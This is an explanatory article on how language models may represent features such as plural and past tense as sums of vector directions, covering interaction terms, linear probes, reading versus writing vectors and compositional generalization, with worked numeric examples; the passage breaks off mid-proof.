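# How language models represent several features at once as a sum of directions

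## Words, vectors and the claim that features add

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Inside the network, each word becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. That one vector has to carry everything the model represents about the word at that point, such as its meaning, its part of speech, and whether it is plural or refers to the past. Many researchers think these properties combine by addition. On that view, the vector for "were" is approximately the sum of vectors for the verb "be", plural, and past tense. This idea is part of the linear representation hypothesis. It matters most to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, because a sum of known parts is much easier to take apart than an arbitrary vector.

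### From text to vectors

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Were" is usually a single token, while a long or rare word may take several. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A transformer starts from a stored vector for each token (the embedding), passes it through a series of layers, and ends with an unembedding step that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which can bring in information from earlier tokens, and a part that processes each position separately.

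A hidden state is the vector at one token position at one layer. Each layer computes something from the hidden state it receives and adds the result to that state, so the hidden state at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

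The fact that layer outputs add doesn't imply that features add. Suppose one layer outputs a special vector only when a word is both plural and past tense. The residual stream is still exactly a sum of layer outputs, but a plural vector plus a past-tense vector can't account for the special vector, which appears only when both features are present.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, (2, 1, 0) · (1, 3, 0) = 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles. A linear readout is the dot product of a hidden state and a fixed vector, and a probe is a linear readout that a researcher has trained to detect a property. The model's logits are linear readouts of the final hidden state, one for each token in the vocabulary.

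A feature is a property of the input that a model may represent, and its feature direction is the vector that appears in the hidden state when the feature is present. "Property of the input" is a loose phrase. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three tighter definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the last in mind but warned against settling on a definition too early. Plural and past tense are easy cases because grammarians named them long before anyone looked for them in a network.

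### A word that is both plural and past

English makes it surprisingly hard to find one word with both features. Nouns carry number ("key", "keys") and verbs carry tense ("walk", "walked"), but "walked" is the same whether one person walked or fifty did. When Goldsmith and Rosen (2017), in *Geometrical morphology*, set out the forms of "jump" by tense, person and number, all six past-tense cells contain "jumped". The verb "be" is the exception, and it supplies a two-by-two square:

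| | singular | plural |
|---|---|---|
| present | is | are |
| past | was | were |

The square is only approximate, because "were" also goes with "you", even when "you" is one person, and serves as a subjunctive in "if she were here", which is neither plural nor about the past. "Are" also goes with singular "you", and "am" is not in the square. An average over every occurrence of "were" in a large body of text therefore mixes several uses, so a careful experiment would use only contexts like "the dogs were". In Spanish and Russian, past-tense verbs mark the plural regularly. Spanish has "habló" for "he or she spoke" and "hablaron" for "they spoke", and Russian has "chital" for "he was reading" and "chitali" for "they were reading". A model trained on either language therefore has examples of the past plural in thousands of verbs.

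A model may also need to combine plural and past before any verb has appeared. After "Yesterday the keys", a good prediction gives "were" a high score and "was", "are" and "is" lower ones. The hidden state at "keys" must then hold both plural, which comes from the token itself, and past, which comes from "Yesterday" two tokens earlier. Hidden states often hold information about other tokens, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" for these vectors. So x(were) can mean either the hidden state at "were" or the one just before it, and the additive claim makes sense for both.

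### The interaction term

Take "is" as the starting point and write x for the hidden state. The additive claim is then

x(is) = base  
x(are) = base + plural  
x(was) = base + past  
x(were) = base + plural + past

where "base" covers everything the four forms share. The same plural vector has to do for the present and the past. One can always find vectors that satisfy the first three lines, just by defining plural as x(are) − x(is) and past as x(was) − x(is). All the content of the claim is in the fourth line. What is left over when it fails is the interaction term:

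interaction = x(were) − x(was) − x(are) + x(is)

If the code is exactly additive, this is the zero vector, and the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. (Starting from a different corner changes the sign of the interaction term at most.)

In an invented three-dimensional example, base is (2, 1, 0), plural is (1, 3, 0) and past is (0, 1, 2). Adding them gives (2, 1, 0) for "is", (3, 4, 0) for "are", (2, 2, 2) for "was" and (3, 5, 2) for "were", so the interaction term is (0, 0, 0). If "were" is instead (3, 5, 4) and the other three words stay the same, the interaction term is (0, 0, 2), which means that past tense shifts a plural verb further than it shifts a singular one.

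The interaction term is unlikely to be exactly zero in a trained network, so we compare its length with the lengths of the plural and past vectors. If the four word vectors were unrelated, with random coordinates of equal spread, the interaction term would be about √2, or 1.4, times as long as the plural vector, because it combines four word vectors and the plural vector combines only two. A ratio far below 1.4 is evidence of additive structure, though not necessarily of a perfect sum.

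If additivity fails, one can always restore it by counting "plural and past at once" as a separate feature, with the interaction term as its direction. Every square then adds up. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. The claim that features add can therefore be tested only against a list of features fixed in advance, here number and tense.

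### Inflection on a hypercube

The idea that grammatical features add also appears in linguistics, without neural networks. Goldsmith and Rosen describe English verb inflection in a seven-dimensional space whose dimensions are past, present, first person, second person, third person, singular and plural. Each slot in a verb's table is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The slot for "they jumped" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Each ending is a vector of length 1 in the same space, and the grammar selects the ending whose dot product with the slot's point is largest. For a word with several endings, it selects the set whose vector sum is closest to that point.

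The starting vector for "-ed" comes from counting how often the ending occurs with each feature value in the table: six times with past, never with present, twice with each person, and three times each with singular and plural. Dividing the counts by √66 gives the vector a length of 1. At the corner for "they jumped", "-ed" then scores 1.35, while "-s" and no ending each score 0.58. The weights on singular and plural are equal because "-ed" does not depend on number.

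The same counting mostly works for "be". In the slot for "they", "were" scores 1.41 and "was" scores 0.95. But in the slot for singular "you", "was" scores 1.26 and "were" scores 1.24, so the procedure produces "you was", which is wrong in standard English, though many dialects use it. Goldsmith and Rosen anticipate that counts alone will sometimes give the wrong form, and add a learning rule to adjust the vectors.

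The corners of the cube satisfy the additive claim automatically, because each feature value was assigned its own axis by hand. If a language model has directions for plural and past, it learned them during training, and they need not line up with individual coordinates or be at right angles to each other.

### What "independent" can mean

People often say that features add because they are "independent", and the word covers at least four different things.

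Plural and past combine freely, so all four combinations of having or lacking each feature occur. Past and present do not, since no verb form is both. Free combination makes it possible to find the separate summands. If plural and past always occurred together, we would see only base and base + plural + past, and any way of dividing the total between the two features would fit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the same point about features that always occur together. They also prove a result for features that occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. Suppose that hidden states are sums of a few such features each, drawn from a large stock with suitably spread-out directions. Then any smaller stock that still describes every hidden state exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They give the example of someone who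 sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which is economical for that scene but not for a tree by itself.

Statistical independence depends on how often features occur together. If 30% of the verbs in a collection of texts are plural and 40% are past tense, independence means that 12% are both. Features that combine freely can easily fail to be independent, for instance if the past-tense passages are mostly about one person. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) use this sense of independence in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* when they ask whether an apparent multi-dimensional feature is really two simpler ones. One way for it to count as two is for its probability distribution to factor into a product of two distributions.

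Linear independence is a property of the vectors, not of the texts. A set of vectors is linearly independent when none is a weighted sum of the others, which for two vectors means that neither is a multiple of the other. A code can be additive even when its vectors are not linearly independent. Suppose the vector for past is exactly twice the vector for plural. The four forms then lie on one line, with "is" at 0 steps from the base, "are" at 1, "was" at 2 and "were" at 3. The interaction term is zero, so the code is still additive. But the singular form "was" lies between the plural forms "are" and "were", so no single dot product with a cutoff can separate plural from singular.

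Orthogonality, which means a dot product of zero, is stricter still. In the invented example above, plural and past have a dot product of 3, so they are not orthogonal, but their sum is exact and both features can be read from it exactly. Exact reading only requires each feature's readout to be orthogonal to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with a "cat" vector and a "happy" vector drawn at an oblique angle, where such readouts recover both features perfectly. Finding that two feature directions are nearly orthogonal is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal too.

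### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The best-known early evidence came from vectors for single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". This is the square again with different labels, royal and female in place of plural and past, and the analogy holds to the extent that the interaction term is small. (How often such analogies succeed varies a good deal from one relation to another.)

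The name became common only after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted papers that use the phrase and found 2 from 2022, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. The 2022 formulation calls a representation linear if each feature has a direction, and writes the presence of several features as a weighted sum of their directions:

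x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here each a is a feature direction, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. z can be 0 or 1 for grammatical number, but it could take any value in between for a feature such as how angry a sentence is.

That formulation combines two claims, and Chris Olah, who helped write it, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated them. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt, but if hidden states aren't sums, researchers have to start over on basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis in nearly the same way and dispute only the one-dimensional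 claim. Their best-known example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) defines the hypothesis by the sum from the outset.

Either claim can hold without the other. The model could represent the day of the week as a point on a circle and still add that whole vector to the rest of the hidden state. A feature can also have its own direction when features don't add, as in the altered example above. With "were" at (3, 5, 4), the third coordinate is 0 for both present forms and positive for both past forms, so a probe on that coordinate would detect past tense without error even though the interaction term is not zero. Much of the evidence people cite for the hypothesis consists of successful probes, but a successful probe for one feature does not establish that hidden states are sums.

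In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, that some do. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Lee and colleagues go further and consider the strong version refuted by circular and other non-linear examples. They object that the weak version can't be refuted, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They also describe a causal version, based on pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". In this version, the differences lie in a shared subspace, a probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the hidden state can change it. The supporting theory covers only the final layer.

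Their remedy is to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts for each claim, and whether the feature is claimed to be linearly readable or actually used by the model to produce its output. This is sensible, but it still treats features one at a time, and addition involves at least two. To make the claim testable for plural and past tense, a researcher would specify a model, a layer and a set of sentences covering all four combinations, and then state how small the interaction term should be.

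## How one dot product reads one feature out of a sum

Suppose the interaction term is zero, so the hidden state at "were" is base + plural + past. The next layer receives only this sum, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, with no record of which part came from which feature. One dot product can still recover plural, whatever the tense, as long as the plural direction isn't a combination of the other directions.

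### The condition for an exact reading

Take the general formula again, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, with directions a and strengths z. A dot product distributes over addition, so any fixed vector r gives

r·x = z₁(r·a₁) + z₂(r·a₂) + … + zₘ(r·aₘ)

The numbers in brackets depend only on r and the directions, so they stay the same from one text to the next. For r·x to equal z₁ whatever the other strengths happen to be, r must satisfy

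r·a₁ = 1  
r·aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j

If feature 1 is plural, the dot product with such an r is 1 for "are" and "were" and 0 for "is" and "was". The strengths of the other features don't affect the result, so a layer can read whether a word is singular or plural without first computing its tense, person or meaning.

Such an r exists exactly when a₁ lies outside the span of the other directions, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If a₁ lies in the span, the conditions on r conflict. For example, if a₁ = 2a₂ + a₃, then r·a₂ = 0 and r·a₃ = 0 force r·a₁ to be 0 instead of the required 1. If a₁ lies outside the span, subtracting the nearest point in the span from a₁ leaves a nonzero vector p that is orthogonal to every other direction and satisfies p·a₁ = p·p. Dividing p by p·p gives an r that meets both conditions.

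Therefore, if the feature directions are linearly independent, a dot product can read out each feature exactly. The directions are not independent in the case where past was exactly twice plural, because plural then lies in the span of past.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d linearly independent directions, so a model with more features than dimensions can't have exact readouts for all of them, though it can have good approximate ones if few features are active at a time. With fewer features than dimensions, the readout r is not unique, because adding any vector orthogonal to all the feature directions leaves every reading unchanged. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) points out that the condition r·a₁ = 1 alone has infinitely many solutions, and that most of the information about which one to use comes from what the readout must filter out.

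The base adds r·base to every reading. If the base never changes, subtracting a constant removes this term. But the base differs between "were" and "walked" because the verbs have different meanings. In that case, the base is itself a sum of other features, and r must also be orthogonal to their directions.

### Reading "were" in two dimensions

Leave the base out and let

plural = (1, 0)  
past = (0.6, 0.8)

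Both vectors have length 1. Their dot product is 0.6, so they are about 53° apart. The hidden state for "were" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8).

The dot product of "were" with the plural direction is 1.6 instead of 1, because past points partly the same way and adds 0.6. Using the vector (1, −0.75) instead corrects for this. Its dot product with plural is 1 and with past is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its dot product with "were" is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The vector (0, 1.25) does the same for past.

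| | hidden state | dot product with plural (1, 0) | readout for plural (1, −0.75) | readout for past (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| are | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| was | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| were | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

Someone doing this by hand would probably solve two equations, plural + 0.6 × past = 1.6 and 0.8 × past = 0.8. The second gives past = 1, and the first then gives plural = 1. The dot product with (1, −0.75) does the same substitution in one step. Only past contributes to the second coordinate, and it contributes three quarters as much to the first, so subtracting three quarters of the second coordinate from the first leaves only plural. If past were 17 times as strong, the hidden state would be (11.2, 13.6), and the plural reading would still be 11.2 − 0.75 × 13.6 = 1.

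The correction also amplifies noise, meaning variation in the hidden state that no list of features accounts for. If this noise has the same spread in every direction, the noise in a reading is proportional to the length of the readout vector. Both corrected readouts have length 1.25, so they amplify the noise by a factor of 1.25, compared with 1 for a feature direction of length 1. In general, the factor is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two feature directions (or, with more than two features, between one direction and the span of all the others). It is 1 at right angles, 2 at 30° and almost 6 at 10°. Features with nearly parallel directions are therefore still readable in principle, but a little noise is enough to make the reading unreliable.

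In this example, the correction improves the readout even though it adds noise. The plain dot product with the plural direction gives 0 and 0.6 for the singular forms and 1 and 1.6 for the plural ones. A cutoff at 0.8 sorts them correctly, but the gap between the two groups is only 0.4. The corrected readout has a gap of 1, or 0.8 after allowing for the extra noise, which is still twice the plain dot product's gap.

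### The vector that writes a feature and the vector that reads it

A layer that marks a word as plural adds (1, 0) to the hidden state. A later layer reads the word's grammatical number by taking the dot product of the hidden state with (1, −0.75). Either vector could be called the "plural direction", so they are easy to confuse.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave the classic statement of the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the writing vector an activation pattern and the reading vector an extraction filter. In their simplest example, one measurement channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only in the first channel.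 Anyone who read the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

They also give a noisier example, in which two groups differ in channel 1 but have the same average in channel 2. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the group label, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by putting twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the classifier can use channel 2 to cancel the noise in channel 1.

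How far the best filter departs from the pattern depends on how strong the interference from other features is relative to the noise. The best filter is the pattern itself when the only disturbance is noise with equal spread in every direction, and it is exactly orthogonal to the other feature when that feature is the only disturbance. When both are present, it lies in between. For example, suppose plural and past vary independently, and the noise in each coordinate has the same variance as each feature. The readout for plural with the smallest average squared error then points along (1, −0.29), which is well short of orthogonal to past.

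In two dimensions without noise, the plural readout must be orthogonal to the past direction, (0.6, 0.8), so it can only lie along one line. Changing the plural direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would change the readout's length and sign but keep it on that line. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes more generally that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the disturbance it must filter out. The weights of a probe trained to detect plural may therefore not show how the language model represents plural.

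Haufe and colleagues prove that one can recover the pattern from the filter. For a single readout, the covariances of the coordinates of x with the output r·x form a vector proportional to the pattern. In the plural example, with plural and past again varying independently and no noise, the covariances of the two coordinates with (1, −0.75)·x are proportional to (1, 0), the plural direction. This method relies on everything else in x being uncorrelated with the reading. If most of the plural verbs in the sample are also past tense, the result will include some of the past direction.

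Garg and colleagues worked out how far a feature's reading and writing vectors can diverge. They construct sets of features in which each feature's reading vector is almost orthogonal to its writing vector, while the writing vectors of different features are almost parallel, and every readout is still accurate. They do this by adding one large shared vector to all the writing vectors and a different large shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the reading vectors. The shared vectors barely change the dot products between reading and writing vectors, but they largely determine the angles. These constructions need long vectors, because if r·a = 1, the cosine of the angle between r and a is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In the two-dimensional example the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37°, and if both vectors had length 1 they would have to coincide. Limits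 on length therefore keep reading and writing directions close together. Garg and colleagues apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break hidden states into features. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for reading each feature and another for writing it. There has been some confusion about which set gives the feature's "true" direction, but on this account the feature has both a reading direction and a writing direction.

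The choice between the writing vector and the reading vector matters when a researcher wants to change a hidden state. Adding the plural writing vector (1, 0) to "was" gives (1.6, 0.8), which is "were". Adding the plural reading vector instead, scaled to (0.64, −0.48) so that it also raises the plural reading by 1, gives (1.24, 0.32). The plural reading is then 1, as intended, but the past reading falls from 1 to 0.4.

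*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports a similar experiment on LLaMA-2 models, with truth in place of plural. The researchers used true and false statements about cities to find two directions. They found one by logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, and the other by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. This difference of averages estimates the writing vector if the two groups are otherwise alike. They then added or subtracted each direction, with the lengths scaled as in the example above, while the model judged statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". On their measure, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with as much confidence as it has in true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction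 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

*The Geometry of Truth* uses a hypothetical drawing to show how overlapping features would explain this gap, but the experiment did not identify those features. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared (0.58 against 0.55), and logistic regression did slightly better at turning true statements into false ones. So we can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether it is a good vector to add.

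### What does the reading inside a transformer

Researchers use linear readouts partly because they are simple, but transformers use them too. Elhage and colleagues describe every layer as starting with a linear map of the residual stream. This map computes a set of dot products in parallel.

Each neuron in the part of the layer that processes positions separately takes the dot product of its vector of input weights with the hidden state, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 8,192 such neurons in each of its 16 layers, and its hidden state has 2,048 dimensions.

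An attention head uses three linear maps to produce vectors called queries, keys and values. The dot product of a query at one position with a key at an earlier position determines how much the head copies from the earlier position. The value map determines what it copies, and a fourth linear map writes the result to the residual stream. The unembedding is a set of linear readouts, and a researcher's probe is another linear readout that isn't part of the model.

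Most models rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it, a step called layer normalization. The scale factor varies from input to input, so a plural reading of 1 might become 0.8 in one sentence and 1.1 in another. All the readings at a given position change by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

Subject-verb agreement is an example of these parts working together. In "The key to the cabinet is", the model has to predict "is" at "cabinet", using the grammatical number of "key". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and a single attention head in Pythia-1B can capture the main route from the subject to the verb, and that the information passes through a one-dimensional channel in that head. The head therefore only has to carry one value, which is what a linear readout produces.

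Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced the next step in Gemma 2B, another small open model. One attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's grammatical number along a single direction at the position just before the verb. Neuron 2069 in the same layer then reads that direction. The dot product of the head's output with one of the neuron's input weight vectors is positive when the subject is plural and negative when it is singular. A positive value of the neuron raises the logits of "are" and "were", and a negative value raises those of "is", "was" and "has". Since the neuron promotes both "are" and "were", the choice between them must come from elsewhere in the model.

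This measurement covers only the head's contribution, and the neuron receives the whole hidden state. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà also intervened by adding the number direction, which they found from English sentences, to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to predicting plural Spanish verbs. Its top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same, which is expected if later components can read number separately from the rest.

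### A neuron for "plural and past"

To predict or process "were" in particular, a model may need a quantity that is high only when both features are present. A neuron can compute it from the two readings. The simplest common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Consider

ReLU(plural reading + past reading − 1)

The neuron outputs 0 for "is", "are" and "was", and 1 for "were". It needs only one dot product, because the dot product with the sum of the two readout vectors equals the sum of the two readings. In the worked example, (1, −0.75) + (0, 1.25) = (1, 0.5), so the neuron has input weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1. For "were" it computes 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, and for "was" it computes 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.

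With this bias, "are" and "was" sit exactly at the threshold, so any positive noise would produce a small false signal. A bias of −1.5 is safer because "were" then gives 0.5, while "are" and "was" reach −0.5 before the ReLU and so give 0.

Other combinations are just as easy. For "plural but not past", ReLU(plural reading − past reading) is 1 for "are" and 0 for the rest. "Plural or past" takes two neurons if the output has to be exactly 1 whether the word is plural, past or both: ReLU(plural reading + past reading) − ReLU(plural reading + past reading − 1).

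Each neuron in Gemma has two input weight vectors instead of one. It passes one dot product through a smooth version of ReLU and multiplies the result by the other dot product. If one vector reads the plural feature and the other reads the past feature, the product is about 0.84 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

A nonlinear function can combine features that the neuron has already read, but it can't correct a bad reading. Garg and colleagues prove this for any increasing function, with or without a bias. If the dot products for "was" and "were" are in the wrong order, an increasing function leaves them that way. A single neuron with an increasing function can therefore pick out a feature only where a linear readout with a cutoff could too.

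The neuron's output goes back into the residual stream as an interaction term. A hidden state can therefore be an exact sum when a layer reads it but not after the layer writes to it, and the model may rely on both.

### One unit per combination, and dense codes

Sums are not the only way to store features in a vector. The oldest alternative is what Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation, with one computing element for each entity. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe later drew up a series of small codes for colored shapes, from local to highly distributed, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares what a linear readout can get from each of them. (The two works share a main title; Olah's is an informal note.)

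With four colors and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination, such as "red circle". An additive code needs eight, one for each color and one for each shape, and turns on two at a time. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, one for each combination.

The four forms of "be" make a smaller version of the same comparison:

| | is | are | was | were |
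|---|---|---|---|---|
| one unit per form | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| additive code | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| a dense code | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

A linear readout with a cutoff can select any set of forms from the local code by putting a weight of 1 on the units for those forms and 0 on the others. There are 16 possible sets, including the empty set and the full set. Olah's example is a neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles.

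With the additive code, one dot product cannot separate two of the 16 sets, {is, were} and {are, was}, from the remaining words. These are the two versions of the exclusive-or function. It can still separate the sets that a grammar is likely to need, which are the plurals, the past forms, and each form alone.

The dense code in the table uses the same four points with different labels, so a dot product with a cutoff can again pick out all but two sets. Here those two sets are the plurals and the singulars. The vectors for "are" and "were" add up to (1, 1), and so do the vectors for "is" and "was". Any dot product therefore gives the two pairs the same total, so it can't be above a cutoff for both plurals and below it for both singulars. A dot product can still pick out past tense, because the first unit encodes it directly. For larger dense codes, Olah notes that a linear readout can't generally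 select most colors or shapes.

The dense code can hold more items. According to Olah, m units can hold only about m features that combine freely. If the items never combine, the number that fit grows exponentially with m, but recovering them takes a nonlinear step. A language model plausibly needs far more features than it has dimensions and also needs to combine them. Thorpe describes an intermediate code that has some of the extra capacity and still allows some combining. In it, "green" is a pair of units switched on together and "square" is another pair, with individual units shared among colors or among shapes. The code can still combine a color with a shape, but its features are directions that don't line up with single units, like the past direction (0.6, 0.8) in the worked example.

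The local code also shows that a probe can detect a property without the code having a separate unit for it. A probe with weight 1 on every unit for a red shape and 0 elsewhere detects red without error, even though the code has units only for "red circle", "red square" and so on, and none for "red". Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that such a code has a "red" feature. Similarly, the weights (0, 1, 0, 1) detect plural perfectly in the local code for "be". But the interaction term there is (1, −1, −1, 1), with length 2, and the plural vector x(are) − x(is) is (−1, 1, 0, 0), with length √2. The ratio is 1.4, the same as for four unrelated vectors. The probe succeeds because the four vectors are linearly independent, so for any set of labels there is a readout that matches them.

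A neuron in the next layer might use exactly the probe's weights, which would make plural a real feature one layer later, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that this happens. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, cautions that probes often find features with no causal effect on the model, so it also changes the hidden states. Changing the vectors also distinguishes the additive code from the local code here. Adding x(are) − x(is) to the vector for "was" produces the vector for "were" in the additive code, but in the local code it produces (−1, 1, 1, 0), which isn't the vector for any of the four forms.

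## Why a readout learned on some combinations works on others

When the feature directions are linearly independent, an exact readout exists for each feature. But a probe, or a neuron in a later layer, learns its weights from training data, which rarely cover every combination of features. If k features take n values each, there are n^k combinations, but an additive code builds them all from n·k vectors, one for each value of each feature. For example, the third-person forms of a thousand Spanish verbs, singular or plural and present or past, are 4,000 combinations built from 1,004 vectors. One version of dSprites, a collection of simple images, has 10 colors, 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 orientations and 10 positions along each of two axes, so 49 vectors are enough for 180,000 combinations.

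In an additive code, three forms of "be" determine the fourth, because x(were) = x(are) + x(was) − x(is). A readout that gives 1 for "are" and 0 for "is" and "was" must therefore give 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for "were", even if "were" never appeared in the training data. This holds whatever the angle between the plural and past directions. The angle matters when a classifier is trained in the usual way, because that training only pushes plurals to one side of a cutoff and singulars to the other, without requiring exact values.

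### Training on three forms and testing on the fourth

Leave the base out again and let

plural = (1, 0)  
past = (−0.6, 0.8)

Both vectors have length 1, and they are about 127° apart. "Is" is at (0, 0), "are" at (1, 0), "was" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "were" at (0.4, 0.8). We train a plural detector on the first three and test it on "were".

Researchers train most probes by gradient descent on cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training gradually moves the boundary toward the maximum-margin one, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on both sides. "Are" is the only plural in the training set, and the nearest singular is "is". The boundary therefore ends up halfway between them, and the detector labels a word plural if its first coordinate is above 0.5. The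 first coordinate of "were" is 0.4, so the detector classifies it as singular.

The dot product with (1, 0.75) would have been a correct readout, because it is 0 for both singular forms and 1 for both plural forms, including "were" (0.4 + 0.6 = 1). But with a cutoff at 0.5, its boundary is only 0.4 from the nearest training examples, while the faulty detector's boundary is 0.5 away. Maximum-margin training therefore produces the faulty detector.

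The outcome also depends on which form we hold out:

| held-out form | learned rule for plural | value for the held-out form | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| were | first coordinate above 0.5 | 0.4 | wrong |
| is | first coordinate above −0.1 | 0 | wrong |
| was | dot product with (1, 0.75) above 0.5 | 0 | right |
| are | dot product with (1, 0.75) above 0.5 | 1 | right |

If past is (0, 1) instead, at right angles to plural, all four training sets give the same rule, "first coordinate above 0.5", and it is always right. When the two vectors have equal length, any angle between 60° and 120° also gives the right labels. When past is twice as long as plural, the range shrinks to about 76° to 104°. The earlier example, with past at (0.6, 0.8), has an angle of 53°, which is outside both ranges, and the detector fails there on "was" and "are".

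### Three requirements and what they imply

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a general version of this. They take a fixed network that turns inputs into vectors, train linear readouts on some of the combinations, and ask what the vectors must look like if the readouts are to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

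- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the space must exist where the readouts output that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted training set must classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, which is listed because it sets a minimum for the number of dimensions. Stability is by far the most demanding condition. In the example above, an angle of 127° violates transferability. An angle of 106°, with past at (−0.28, 0.96), satisfies transferability but violates stability. At 106°, the detectors from all four training sets give correct labels, but the one trained without "were" gives "were" a value of 0.72, and the one trained without "was" gives "were" a value of 1.

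The theorem covers features with two values, linear readouts, and gradient descent on cross-entropy. It holds under either of two rules for which training sets are permitted. For k features, the first rule permits any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, which is one more than half. Under the second, a set consists of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single feature. With ten features, a set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. For plural and past, both rules give three of the four forms. If the three requirements hold under either rule, every vector is an exact sum of one vector per feature, and the difference vectors of different features are orthogonal.

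The proof is easiest to follow for "be". Stability makes the readout weights the same for all training sets. We can scale the plural readout, including its constant term, so that the training examples nearest the boundary score +1 on the plural side and −1 on the singular side. When the training set is "is", "are" and "was", "are" is the only plural, so it is the nearest example on its side and scores exactly +1. Each of the four forms is the only one of its number in some training set, so both plurals score exactly +1 and both singulars exactly −1, whatever their tense. Likewise, the past readout gives +1 to both past forms and −1 to both present forms.

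The weights of a maximum-margin detector point along the shortest line between the two classes, where a class includes the points between its examples. With "is", "are" and "was", this line runs from "are" to some point y₁ on the segment between "is" and "was". With "is", "are" and "were", it runs from some point y₂ on the segment between "are" and "were" to "is". The weights are the same in both cases, so the two lines have the same length and direction:

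y₁ − x(are) = x(is) − y₂

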